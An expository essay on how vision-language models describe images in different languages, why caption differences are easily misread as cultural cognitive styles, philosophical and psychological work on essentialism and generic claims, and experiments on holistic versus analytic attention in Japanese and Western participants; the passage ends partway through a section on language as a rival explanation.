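# Cultural stereotypes in AI image description: how to compare cultures without reducing them to a style

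## How AI describes images, and how claims about cultural styles arise

An image description, or caption, is a text about what an image shows. Vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and produce text, now write large numbers of captions in dozens of languages. Captions of the same photograph can differ between languages in more than vocabulary. For example, an English caption may begin with a motorbike, while the Japanese one may begin with the beach where it stands.

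Differences of this kind can come from a model's training, the wording of the request, the method of measurement or the psychological theory used to interpret the captions, and then be mistaken for cultural differences. Some researchers treat them as signs of culture. They call the Japanese caption "holistic" because it describes the whole scene, and the English one "analytic" because it focuses on the main object.

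### How a model writes a description

In *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on vision-language models, Vo (2026) divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. In a common design, the encoder cuts the image into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. At that size, a 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 squares. The encoder then mixes information between squares, so the numbers for a patch of sand also carry information about the motorbike on it. The joining mechanism converts the results into "visual tokens" that the language model can combine with the words of the prompt.

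The language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the text so far, and picks one. With v for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the description, and leaving the prompt out of the notation:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

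The opening words of a description constrain everything after them. Many systems also pick tokens partly at random, favoring the more probable ones. The same image and prompt can therefore give different descriptions on two runs, so a single pair of captions is very weak evidence for any claim.

### What changes the description

How a model describes images depends heavily on its training data, much of which is dominated by English. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, note that most samples in popular web collections of images and text are in English, partly because automatic filters favour it. LLaVA, one of the models they examined, learned from English image data, but it can write captions in other languages because of the language model inside it. Training material for other languages often starts from what English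 speakers noticed in a picture, a bias that *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) tries to correct with a small amount of text by native speakers. The mix of languages also varies between developers. For Qwen3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists web captions that are mostly in Chinese and English.

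Each model also has its own way of describing images. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 10,000 images and the same three English prompts, ranging from "Describe the image" to a request for every visible element. They then trained a classifier to identify which model had written a caption. It was right 99.53% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's captions emphasized lighting and Gemini 1.5 Pro's emphasized camera angle, while GPT-4o's were compact summaries of the main objects. In a test with three of the models, the classifier was still over 95% accurate after the captions were paraphrased, so the models differ in what they mention as well as in how they phrase it. Comparing a Japanese model with an English one from another company therefore requires accounting for differences of this size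 before attributing any to culture.

The prompt language, in which a user requests and receives a description, also affects the output, and some of its effects are differences in competence. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) paired correct captions in other languages with incorrect ones in English, and most models favoured the English captions. This bias was strongest in Gemma 3 and weakest in Qwen 3. It is also unclear how similar descriptions in different languages should be. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) describes a conflict between language neutrality, which means treating a picture of a dog the same way in every language, and cultural awareness, which means adapting the output to its readers' setting.

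Instructions can set the order of a description. Be My AI, an app for blind users, is instructed to begin its first description with a noun phrase where that is natural in the language (Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles, 2025, *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models*). For museum descriptions written for blind visitors, by contrast, *A Pilot Study on Curator-Guided Multilingual Art Description* (2026) calls for "orientation-first" texts, which give the picture's overall layout before its details. Human captioners also follow instructions. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (Berger and Ponti, 2024) reprints the guidelines for one large multilingual collection, in which annotators identify the main object in the first of six steps and reach the background in the fifth.

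Descriptions also depend on the image. Berger and Ponti found that, in the same collection, descriptions in all 31 languages studied mentioned more things for photographs from Japanese-speaking areas than for photographs from English-speaking areas. A study that shows one model pictures of Kyoto and another pictures of Kansas will therefore find a difference whatever languages the models use.

### Who relies on these descriptions

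Blind and low-vision people have the most at stake, because someone who cannot see a photograph has few ways to catch a description that replaces what is there with what is typical. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) traces their move from relying on friends, paid interpreters and volunteers to using tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Be My AI. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an app that ran on GPT-4o. Across 551 diary entries, the descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 in the team's earlier study of an older captioning model. Answers to follow-up questions were much less reliable, with 22.2% incorrect, including some about medication doses.

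Museums write for the same readers. The Cleveland Museum of Art's *Making Art Accessible to All* explains how the museum set out to describe the primary images of all of its more than 68,000 objects. Staff wrote the first descriptions by hand, and Google's Gemini produced the rest under a style guide that limits each description to 75 words and to what the image shows. The descriptions went online in spring 2026, according to the museum's *AI in Service of Art, Learning, and Accessibility*. The National Gallery of Art in Washington has built a similar system for every primary image in its collection. Bobinac and Demarest (2026) presented both systems at a museum technology conference in October. Nasjonalmuseet, Norway's national museum, is running a pilot, and its *Responsible use of AI in the collection* similarly limits descriptions to observable elements, with no guesses about meaning.

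Some image descriptions have no human readers. Turgeon and Au (2026), of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, treat them as input to a search engine that covers 550,000 objects. A visitor who types "mythical beasts", or searches in Chinese, never reads the description that brings up a work.

Developers also use descriptions to train later models. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the success of today's image generators partly to relabelling by vision-language models. The Qwen team used a version of an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to rewrite web captions for Qwen3-VL, and the experiments in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) use captions from a version of that same model. One captioner's habits can therefore pass to several later models, though they may weaken in the process. When Tao and colleagues had image generators draw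 pictures from three models' captions, a classifier identified from the picture which model had written the caption only about half the time, compared with a third by chance.

### How researchers compare descriptions

A comparison normally starts from the same images, with captions in several languages. Ye and colleagues took captions written by people in seven languages and had GPT-4 translate them all into English, because most tools for analysing text work best in English. Another model then broke each caption down into objects, attributes and relations, and the researchers counted them. Since two speakers of the same language also write different captions, the researchers tested whether a mixed-language set covered more of these than a single-language set. The mixed-language sets covered more, both for captions written by people and for captions generated by models.

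Berger and Ponti measured something slightly different, the *saliency* of a thing, which is the share of an image's captions in one language that mention it. One photograph in their collection shows Balinese dancers. Both Indonesian captions mention dancers, so the saliency of "dancer" in Indonesian is 2/2, or 1. Only one of the three Dutch captions does, so its saliency in Dutch is 1/3. These figures can rest on few captions, since the collection employed only two annotators per language.

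Word counts ignore the order in which a caption mentions things. To analyze order, some researchers use a judge model, a language model that classifies the outputs of other models. In *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, Sabir, Azinovič and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label Japanese and English captions "holistic" if they opened with the background and "analytic" if they opened with the object. These labels interpret the order as a cognitive style, which the order alone does not establish.

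Each of these methods measures a *proxy* for culture, something countable that stands in for it, and the proxy is usually language. Portuguese is a poor proxy for Brazilian culture because people in Portugal and Mozambique speak it too. Language is an even poorer proxy when a model writes the description. *MELLA* (2025) found models that wrote fluent, detailed descriptions in a language but missed what its speakers would recognise in the picture.

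A *confounder* is a second difference between the compared groups that could produce the result by itself. Berger and Ponti found that Japanese captions mention clothing about twice as often as English captions of the same photographs. But the two groups of writers followed different rules. The English writers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, while the Japanese writers had to write one sentence of more than 15 characters. Neither rule mentions clothing, so the rules may well not explain this result, but they could easily explain a difference in how much background the captions contain.

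### The theory behind most claims of style

The words "holistic" and "analytic" come from Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Systems of Thought*. They define holistic thought as attending to the context or field as a whole, including the relations between a central object and its surroundings, and preferring to explain events by those relations. Analytic thought means detaching the object from its context, assigning it to a category by its attributes and explaining its behaviour by rules about the category. Each is a *cognitive style*, a supposedly stable way of attending and reasoning. The theory associates holistic thought with East Asia and analytic thought with the West. It traces the contrast to ancient China and ancient Greece, whose different social organisation, on this account, directed attention to different things. Its evidence about living people comes mostly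 from experiments that compare East Asian and Western participants. The theory covers logic, causal explanation and attitudes to contradiction as well as perception, so the order of nouns in a caption relates to only a small part of it.

### From a caption to a people

Suppose a model, asked in Japanese about a photograph, produces a sentence that means "On a rainy street, a woman waits under a red umbrella." Many of its other Japanese captions have the same shape. A report of this can grow as follows:

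| Wording | What has changed |
|---|---|
| This model's Japanese captions often start with the setting. | Nothing yet. The sentence covers one model and the images it described. |
| Japanese captions start with the setting. | The model has gone, and so has "often". |
| Japanese speakers notice the setting first. | The subject is now people instead of software, and word order has become attention. |
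| The Japanese see holistically. | A habit of attention has become a trait of a nation, under the theory's name. |

The first and last sentences make different claims, although each step looks like a mild paraphrase of the one before. The first could be true because of grammar alone. Japanese puts modifiers before the noun, so the street comes first in the phrase for "a woman on a rainy street". The last is a *generic claim*, a statement about a group with no quantity attached. It is hard to test because finding a Japanese person who ignores backgrounds doesn't make it false.

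Claims in this form easily lead to stereotypes. A *stereotype* attributes a trait to people because they belong to a group. For example, a designer might give a customer a crowded web page because she is Japanese and he assumes she must therefore like context. *Essentialism* is the further belief that members of a group share a fixed inner nature that explains what they do. The designer would be an essentialist if he thought the customer's taste came from having a Japanese mind and would have been the same had she grown up in Toronto. Nisbett and colleagues appeal to social organisation and practice, not to a fixed inner nature, but a reader who sees only the last line of the table may well take the claim as essentialist.

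### Two questions to keep apart

Evaluators need to consider what they can justifiably say about a culture based on AI descriptions. Sabir and colleagues have this question in mind when they write that accounts of cultural cognitive styles should be free of "reductive biases or stereotypes". The people at risk of being stereotyped here are Japanese and English speakers, who may have had no part in writing the captions.

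The other question is whether the descriptions misrepresent the people and things in the image. In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this question using museum objects. They distinguish *instance information*, such as an inscription or a crack that sets one object apart from others of its kind, from *type information*, the recognisable conventions of its culture that the object follows. In some of the descriptions they collected, a model placed the object in a broad artistic tradition while describing a frontal pose as a back view, or visible yellow as gold.

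Checking a caption takes different evidence from checking a claim about a culture. Suppose the Japanese caption said the woman with the umbrella was wearing a kimono, when the photograph shows her in a raincoat. We could identify that error by looking at the photograph. But neither the photograph nor the caption shows how Japanese people look at a rainy street. Finding that out would take evidence from Japanese people.

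## When a claim about a culture is reductive, and what is wrong with it

Suppose a researcher collects that evidence by showing the photograph of the woman with the umbrella to 100 adults in Japan and 100 in the United States and asking each to describe it. In this invented study, 60 of the Japanese participants and 45 of the Americans begin with the street. Even if her sampling was sound, her account of the result can still be *reductive*, meaning that it describes the people in a culture as simpler, or more alike, than the evidence shows them to be.

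### Four faults

"Japanese people begin with the setting" presents a tendency as a universal trait, although 40 of the 100 Japanese participants did something else. The political theorist Anne Phillips (2010), in *What's wrong with essentialism?*, observes that the "all" in such claims is usually implicit, and that even people who firmly believe them allow for exceptions. She doesn't think this excuses the claim. People can allow for exceptions and still believe the rule, and they may then stop noticing those who don't fit it.

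The same sentence can also make the tendency look fixed, as if the 60 would have begun with the street in any decade and after any schooling, but the study covered only one photograph on one day. A claim can imply that a tendency is fixed without mentioning biology. Phillips points out that people treat nations as if they had a permanent character, even though they know nations began at particular times.

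It is also a mistake to use the culture as the explanation, as in "They begin with the setting because their culture is holistic." Phillips does not dispute that there are culturally specific ways of mourning the dead, but she objects to turning "culture x" into an agent that organises people's lives and explains whatever they do. In the umbrella study this explanation would also be circular, because the only evidence that the culture is holistic would be the descriptions it is supposed to explain. Japanese grammar, the way schools teach composition or the wording of the instructions might each produce a gap of 15 points, and the researcher could test each of them.

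Finally, a claim can reduce a whole culture to one side of a contrast, as when it describes Japan only as "holistic" and America only as "analytic." Phillips describes a similar simplification that the anthropologist Gerd Baumann found in Southall, a district of London. Politicians, policy makers and residents divided the population into Sikhs, Hindus, Muslims, African Caribbeans and whites. But many of Baumann's older interviewees identified more with a region such as Punjab or Gujarat, or with a particular Caribbean island, than with these groups. Some younger ones were forming an "Asian" identity that included Sikhs, Hindus and Muslims.

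A claim can have one of these faults without the others, so it helps to check for each separately. For example, "Sixty percent of our Japanese participants began with the setting, because Japanese culture is holistic" is clear about how many participants did this, but its explanation is empty.

Phillips also describes people using a supposed group trait as a test of membership, as when someone decides that a person who likes opera can't really be working class. She considers this the most clearly wrong form of essentialism. An evaluator would be doing it if he marked a model's Japanese captions as "not really Japanese" because they opened with the woman instead of the street, a test that 40 of the Japanese participants would also fail.

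### Correcting one generalisation with another

The philosopher Uma Narayan (1998), in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, explains how trying to respect cultural differences can lead people to make reductive claims. Feminists had come to see that many statements about "women" really described the problems of privileged women, most often white, Western and middle-class, so they began to pay attention to differences among women. But some writers did this by making equally sweeping statements about "Western women", "Indian culture" or "Third World women". They replaced one supposedly uniform group with several, and their contrasts between these groups often repeated colonial ideas about how the West differs from everyone else.

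Narayan finds the same problem in some forms of cultural relativism, the view that each culture's practices should be judged only by its own values. A relativist who defends "the values of culture x" against outsiders assumes that the members of culture x share a single set of values.

A team working on image descriptions could easily repeat this mistake. It might notice that its model describes every picture the way English speakers tend to, and add a "holistic" mode for Japanese users. The intention is good, but this only replaces one standard user with two. Narayan's remedy is to scrutinise generalisations rather than give them up. In a passage that Phillips quotes, she asks people to examine their "empirical accuracy and their political utility or risk".

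### Why groups seem to have essences

Psychologists study people's belief in essences, whether or not it is true, and call it *psychological essentialism*. *Human Natures* (Haslam and Whelan, 2008) reviews research that treats this belief as central to stereotyping and prejudice. Susan Gelman did much of the work on how children come to think this way. People who attribute an essence to a group often expect its traits to be innate and unchangeable. They may also expect the group to have a sharp boundary that people discovered rather than invented.

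These beliefs do not always occur together. *Essentialist beliefs about social categories* (Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst, 2000) reports ratings of 40 social categories on nine elements of essentialism. The elements fell into two independent dimensions: how far a category seemed natural, like a species, and how far it seemed a coherent entity with an inner core. A group can therefore seem to have a core without seeming natural, and people may plausibly see national cultures this way. For example, someone might be comfortable talking about the Japanese mind but embarrassed to talk about Japanese genes.

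Social psychologists call the non-biological version *cultural essentialism*. The psychologist Maykel Verkuyten defines it as treating people as "more or less passive carriers of their culture". It has the same practical effect as a belief in biological essence if the believer thinks that upbringing permanently fixes what a person is like.

Which groups people essentialise varies between societies and periods. In *What a Loaded Generalization*, Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015) argue that people learn from one another to essentialise nationality, race or religion, and that nobody is born doing it. They think generic sentences are an important way people pass it on.

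### What generic sentences convey

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie holds that generic sentences such as "tigers have stripes" express the mind's most basic way of generalising, and that statements with "some", "most" or "all" take more mental effort. If she is right, generics should be especially good at conveying stereotypes. Haslanger (2010) adds in *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground* that a generic can mislead even when facts support it. "Women are submissive" invites the listener to infer that women are submissive by nature, when the cause may be their circumstances.

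Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek published the best-known experiment in 2012. Adults and young children read a picture book about an invented people called Zarpies. One version used generics, such as "Zarpies sleep in tall trees". A second said "This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees", and a third said only "This one sleeps in tall trees". The researchers then asked, among other things, whether a child born to a Zarpie mother but adopted by another woman would grow up with Zarpie traits. Both groups gave more essentialist answers after reading the generic version. In another study in the series, the researchers led parents to think of Zarpies in essentialist terms. The parents then used more than twice as many generic statements about them when talking to their children.

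This shows that generics can encourage essentialism, but not that they are worse than other generalisations, because they were compared with sentences about a single Zarpie. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, a review by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, describes a 2021 study by Elena Hoicka and colleagues that compared generics with sentences about "most" Zarpies. Whether participants read "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" or "most Zarpies sleep in tall trees", they expected a new Zarpie to do the same. Neither group became more inclined to think that a Zarpie raised elsewhere would still do it. Saul (2023) concludes in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* that there is not yet good reason to single out generics.

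The most useful experiment for claims about culture comes from *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (Noyes and Keil, 2020), and involved 240 American children aged four to nine. Each child heard 16 generic statements about an invented people, the Vawnsies. Some children heard biological statements, such as "Vawnsies have super strong fingernails", and others heard cultural ones, such as that Vawnsies spin in circles when the sun goes down. The children then answered two kinds of question that earlier studies had tended to mix together: whether an individual had a trait "because she's a Vawnsie", and whether a Vawnsie baby raised by an American woman would have the trait when older.

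| | Biological traits | Cultural traits |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that a person has the trait because she is a Vawnsie | 91% | 84% |
| Expected the baby raised by an American to have it | 65% | 27% |

The children mostly understood that customs come from upbringing. Four- and five-year-olds did not yet distinguish between the two sorts of trait, but they too leaned towards upbringing. So a listener who hears that the Japanese attend to context may well not take it as a claim about biology. But the first row shows that most children still accepted group membership as the reason for the trait. Some may have meant that Vawnsies bring up their children that way, which is a sensible guess, but the answer includes no practice that anyone could check. A generic about a custom can therefore present the culture as the explanation without calling the trait innate.

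In experiments by Nadya Vasilyeva and colleagues, children and adults readily explained a generic claim about a group by the group's circumstances if the story gave them a cue to do so. Without a cue, they more often explained it by something internal to the people.

Generics may also lead readers to overestimate how many members of a group have a trait. In 2010 Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Gelman told participants that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of some invented animals, "lorches", had purple feathers, and asked whether "Lorches have purple feathers" was true. The percentages at which participants accepted the sentence averaged about 69%. Other participants, given only the sentence, estimated on average that about 96% of lorches had purple feathers. For sentences with "most", the two averages were 77% and 78%. If the same pattern held for cultures, a finding about 60% of a group could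 be restated as a generic, and readers could take it to describe nearly everyone in the group.

Kevin Reuter, Eleonore Neufeld and Guillermo Del Pinal found a flaw in the calculation. A participant who accepts a sentence at all five levels gets an average of (10 + 30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 5 = 50%, although 10% was enough for her. When the three researchers asked directly for the lowest acceptable percentage, "most", "some", "usually" and "typically" also implied a higher percentage than they strictly required. They also found that cooperative speakers tend to choose the phrase that will give listeners roughly the right number. Two of the three wrote the review with Bosse and Sterken, so the review partly assesses their own work, but the arithmetic is sound. Changing "Japanese people" to "most Japanese people" is therefore a weak safeguard, and giving the figures 60 and 45 is a much better one.

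### What makes stereotyping wrong

A compliment that is true on average is harder to object to than a false insult. Suppose "Japanese people are good at taking in a whole scene" is true in the sense that 60% of Japanese adults pass a fair test of the skill, compared with 45% of American adults. A manager needs someone to watch a wall of security monitors. He has read the claim, so he picks Ms Mori, who is Japanese, over Mr Hall, who is American, without testing either.

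If the two candidates are typical of their groups, the chance that Ms Mori has the skill and the other candidate lacks it is 0.60 × 0.55, or 33%. The chance of the reverse is 0.40 × 0.45, or 18%. In the remaining 49% of cases, both have it or neither does. The manager used real information, but Ms Mori is no better than the other candidate in 67% of cases.

Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes and Stereotyping*, defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations that people hold in a way that makes them largely immune to counterevidence. Someone who holds a stereotype sees the expected trait where it is absent and overlooks its opposite. On this account, the statement about averages is not a stereotype, since it is true. The manager's thinking becomes one if he still believes in Ms Mori's gift after she has missed three alarms. This seems right, but if he would gladly change his mind, it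 is hard to explain on this account what Mr Hall could complain about.

Mr Hall would probably say that the manager never looked at him as an individual. Blum takes this complaint seriously, writing that "being seen as an individual is an important form of acknowledgment of persons". The complaint holds even if Ms Mori turns out to be excellent at the job, and it applies as much to her as to Mr Hall, because the manager chose her for her nationality. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, rejects it as a complete theory. She argues that the requirement to treat people as individuals, depending on how one interprets it, either misses some wrongful stereotyping or fails to explain why the stereotyping is wrong. She keeps the objection but gives it a smaller role. Research raises a related difficulty, since a table of percentages describes nobody as an individual, yet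 few people would call it an injustice for that reason.

A third possibility is that stereotyping is wrong because of the harm it does. Mr Hall has lost a job, and Ms Mori may lose one later, because "holistic" is paired with "analytic" and a firm that praises her eye for the whole scene may pass her over when it needs an auditor. Phillips gives a real example of harm from a generalisation with some truth in it. European governments have refused entry to spouses from outside the European Union until they reach 18, 21 or 24, on the grounds that young people from minority families are at greater risk of forced marriage. Phillips accepts that some of these young people are coerced, but objects to treating all such marriages as suspect for that reason.

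The harm account is also incomplete. If the manager believed all this about Japanese people but never hired anyone, no one would be worse off, yet many people would still feel that he was doing Japanese people an injustice. In *Stereotyping as Discrimination*, Beeghly argues that a person can wrongfully discriminate in thought alone, even in someone's favour. In *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping*, she therefore proposes that stereotyping is wrong if it is either disrespectful or harmful.

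Beeghly goes further in her 2025 book, *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, arguing that no single objection covers every case. The wrongs tend to occur together but don't have to. In a review of the book, Puddifoot (2026) finds this compelling but doubts that it will settle many arguments. If one person says that a remark was disrespectful and another denies it, a longer list of possible wrongs won't resolve their disagreement. Appealing to the experience of people who have faced stereotyping may not help either, because Beeghly defines stereotyping so broadly that everyone has experienced it, and deciding in advance whose experience counts most assumes part of the answer.

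Her doubts are fair, but an evaluator rarely needs one verdict on everything. Whoever writes a sentence about a group has to judge whether it is true or misleading. Treating people as individuals matters most when someone uses the sentence to decide something about a person. Harm depends on who acts on the sentence and how, so a flattering, accurate sentence can be acceptable in a journal but unfair in a hiring guide.

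### The case for describing differences

Critics of essentialism can go too far. If every statement about a group is suspect, the safest course is to say that people are much the same everywhere, but that is also a generalisation, often based on a narrow sample. Soylu Yalcinkaya, Estrada-Villalta and Adams (2017), in *The (Biological or Cultural) Essence of Essentialism*, note that mainstream psychology relies disproportionately on research from the perspective of dominant groups. Cultural psychologists object that such research treats the habits of Western participants as the norm for everyone. A textbook that reports how American students look at pictures as how "people" look at pictures overgeneralises as much as a sentence about "the Japanese" does, though the error is harder to notice because no nationality is mentioned.

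This is the strongest argument for cross-cultural comparison, and it applies to image description. If a developer's guidelines tell every captioner to start with the main object, captions that start elsewhere will look like mistakes, and the developer might never learn that some readers find another order more natural. Comparing groups is the way to find out, however strong or weak the evidence for the particular contrast between holistic and analytic attention turns out to be.

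Phillips also argues that if the case for treating cultural groups equally is that people are all fundamentally the same, a minority can seem to lose nothing by adopting the majority's practices. She also cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's reminder that a claim may encourage racist ways of seeing people and still be true.

Some writers defend group generalisations on political grounds. In 1988 the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak wrote of a "strategic" use of essentialism, in which people act together under a name such as "women" while knowing that the category has no essence. She later distanced herself from what she saw as misuses of the idea. In Verkuyten's focus groups in the Netherlands, members of ethnic minorities used an essentialist argument against assimilation, saying that they could not possibly "become just like the Dutch". Ethnic Dutch participants used the same idea, that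 upbringing shapes people permanently, to argue for restricting immigration.

Soylu Yalcinkaya and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 170 people in the United States, 94 of them White and 76 from other racial groups. They measured cultural essentialism by agreement with statements such as "Every racial group has a distinctive, defining culture of their own". On a seven-point scale, each additional point of cultural essentialism predicted 0.36 points less support for affirmative action among White participants and 0.29 points more among the others, after adjustment for age and belief in biological essences. Belief in biological essences did not show this reversal between the groups.

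The result is a good reason not to assume that everyone who speaks of a distinctive culture is looking down on someone. But it is a correlation from one fairly small online sample, and the researchers regret putting Black, Latino, Native American and other participants into a single category. Part of the pattern also depends on the statistical adjustment. Without the adjustment, the correlation between cultural essentialism and support for including minority cultures in public life was only 0.08 among the non-White participants.

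The practical defence of generalising is that nobody can study a society or plan a service without it. Phillips herself accepts that police and social workers may list risk factors for forced marriage, provided that they watch for stereotyping, but she rejects a ban on everyone who fits the description. She also recommends the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of women as a *series*, a group of people whom the same social structures affect but who do not necessarily share an experience or an identity. Japanese speakers could be a series in this sense. They share a grammar, and many have similar schooling. Those things may well affect how they describe a photograph, and a researcher can study the effect without supposing that there is a Japanese way of seeing.

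None of these arguments requires the claim that a trait is universal or fixed. Even Spivak recommends acting under a shared name, not believing in a shared essence. An evaluator who reports that 60% of one group and 45% of another began with the setting records the difference and gives cultural psychologists what they need.

### Criteria that both sides can accept

A critic of essentialism and a cultural psychologist could both ask the following of a claim about a culture:

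- Does it give the size of the difference and the overlap between the groups? A claim that leaves these out cannot be accurate enough for the psychologist, and invites the critic's complaint about universality.
- Is there separate evidence for the cause? The difference in descriptions is one finding. That schooling, grammar or anything else produced it is another, and "their culture" is not yet a cause.
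- Does it keep to the people, the task and the period that the researcher studied? A result from students in Kyoto in 2026 may not hold for their grandparents.
- Does it treat both groups in the same way? If beginning with the street is a Japanese habit that needs explaining, then beginning with the woman is an American habit that needs explaining too.
- Does it leave the rest of the culture open? A difference in how people describe photographs is no evidence about how they reason, vote or bring up children.
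- Could someone use it to judge a person, or to decide who really belongs to the group? A claim about averages doesn't justify either, even when it is true and kind.
- Who would bear the cost of acting on it, and who would bear the cost of ignoring it? For a captioning tool, the first might be a Japanese user who gets a long account of the background when she wanted to know who was in the picture. The second might be a user whose preferred kind of description the developer never thought to offer.

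## What experiments on people show about holistic and analytic attention

The best-known evidence that Japanese people attend more to context than Americans do comes from *Attending holistically versus analytically* (2001). The psychologists Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed Japanese and American college students short cartoons of fish underwater and asked what they had seen. This experiment is among the closest to captioning because the participants had to put a scene into words.

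### The underwater scenes

Each scene lasted about 20 seconds, and participants watched it twice before describing it from memory. The researchers counted the largest, brightest and fastest creatures as salient objects, and such things as the colour of the water, the sea floor and motionless objects as the field. *Culture and Point of View* (Nisbett and Masuda, 2007) reports that the Japanese participants began with the field almost twice as often as the Americans, who were far more likely to begin with a salient object. Over the whole description, the Japanese participants made 65% more observations about the field and mentioned almost twice as many relations between an object and the field. *Cultural variation in eye movements during scene perception* (Chua, Boland and Nisbett, 2005) gives the figure for background information as 60%.

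Both figures are ratios of two averages, so they don't show how many people in each group fitted the pattern. If the Americans averaged 10 remarks about the field and the Japanese averaged 16, the result is "60% more" whether nearly all the Japanese participants made about 16 or a few made 40 and raised the average.

Descriptions also depend on what people think is worth mentioning, not only on what they notice, so the researchers added a recognition test with 45 objects from the scenes and 45 new ones. The old objects appeared against their original background, a new background or no background. The Americans did equally well in all three cases. The Japanese participants made more errors with a new background than with the original one. Removing the background did not significantly hurt their performance, so the conflicting background caused the extra errors.

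Masuda's *The "Michigan Fish" Task* describes a follow-up with still pictures of animals. Students looked at each picture for five seconds and later had to recognise the animals while ignoring any change of background. Participants in general made errors when the background was new, but the effect was stronger for the Japanese students. Context therefore seems to affect both groups, but to different degrees.

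Masuda and Nisbett found a similar difference when they showed people two versions of a short film and asked what had changed. Japanese participants reported more changes to backgrounds and to the positions of things, while Americans reported more changes to the main objects, such as a car's hubcaps.

### Where people look

People might see the same things but remember or report them differently. To test this, Chua and colleagues recorded the eye movements of graduate students at the University of Michigan and analysed the data from 21 Americans and 24 Chinese. The students saw 36 photographs for three seconds each and rated how much they liked them. Every photograph showed a single animal or other object against a detailed background.

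The Americans looked at the object 118 milliseconds sooner on average than the Chinese students, who looked at the background more often. The groups behaved alike for the first 300 to 400 milliseconds. Over the full three seconds, both groups looked at the background more often than the object, probably because the background filled more of the picture.

The Chinese students were also worse at recognising an object when it reappeared against a new background. Chua and colleagues concluded that differences in looking probably underlie the differences in memory, but a footnote in their paper weakens this conclusion. Of the 18 correlations they calculated between eye movements and the effect of a new background on memory, only two were even marginally significant, and neither made obvious sense. It is therefore not clear that the students who looked most at the backgrounds were the ones confused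 by a new background.

Later attempts to find the same eye movements have had mixed results. Ueda and Komiya (2012), in *Cultural Adaptation of Visual Attention*, note that a team led by Kris Evans used the same pictures and procedure but could not reproduce the difference. Chua, Boland and Nisbett had attributed an earlier failure by another team to its pictures, which contained several objects instead of one, but that cannot explain a failure with the same pictures. Ueda and Komiya suggest that the results may differ because the Chinese participants were living in the United States, and the researchers had paid little attention to how long or how recently those participants had been in Chinese surroundings.

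### Watching and describing

Another possibility is that the difference depends on what people are trying to do. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014), in *When Is Perception Top-Down and When Is It Not?*, tested this with a new version of the underwater scenes, in which the main fish had stronger colours and moved quickly. In their first study, 35 European Canadian and 34 Japanese students simply watched the scenes, and the two groups divided their looking time between the fish and the background in much the same way.

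In the second study, 31 Canadian and 35 Japanese students knew beforehand that they would have to describe each video in detail for a minute. This time the Japanese students spent longer looking at the background than the Canadians did, and less time looking at the fish. Both groups still looked at the fish far longer than at the background. The Japanese students' eyes also didn't travel further around the screen than the Canadians' did, so "taking in the whole scene" poorly describes what they did.

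The spoken descriptions differed in the same direction. The researchers checked whether the first sentence about each of the eight videos mentioned the fish, the background or both:

| Average number of videos, out of 8 | Canadian students | Japanese students |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence mentioned the fish | 4.93 | 3.09 |
| First sentence mentioned the background | 2.74 | 4.57 |

A first sentence that mentioned both a fish and the ocean scored one point in each category, whichever came first, so word order within a sentence could not have produced the difference. In contrast, the labels that Sabir and colleagues' judge model gave to captions depend on which element comes first, so word order could affect them.

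Senzaki and colleagues argue that composing a narrative activates meanings shared within a culture, which then guide attention. They found a correlation of 0.61 between how much people favoured the background in their descriptions and how much they favoured it in their gaze. But they calculated this across two groups that differed on both measures, which by itself tends to produce a correlation. Within each group, the correlations between how often people mentioned the fish or the background and how long they looked at it were only about 0.25 to 0.35, and just one of the four was statistically significant. The causal argument also has a problem with timing, because people watched first and spoke afterwards. If composing a description guided their eyes, it must have done so through planning, which the researchers did not measure.

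Masuda and others found a related pattern when European Canadians and Japanese people searched for a difference between alternating pictures. The two groups' eye movements were alike on most measures when the pictures differed. When the pictures were identical, the Canadians concentrated on the main figures, while the Japanese participants divided their attention equally between the figures and the background.

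These results are good evidence that the groups differ, but they do not fit the idea of a fixed way of seeing. At least part of the difference in the underwater experiments may come from people's ideas about what a good description should include.

### Language as a rival explanation

Some of those ideas may come from the language people speak. English usually puts the *figure*, the main thing under discussion, before the *ground*, its setting, while Japanese and Korean usually put the ground first. Manners can reinforce the habit, since a Korean speaker who starts with the main point and skips the setting may sound impatient or rude. *Thinking for speaking* is the psycholinguist Dan Slobin's term for the more general idea that people preparing to speak pick out the features of an event that their language makes easy to express.

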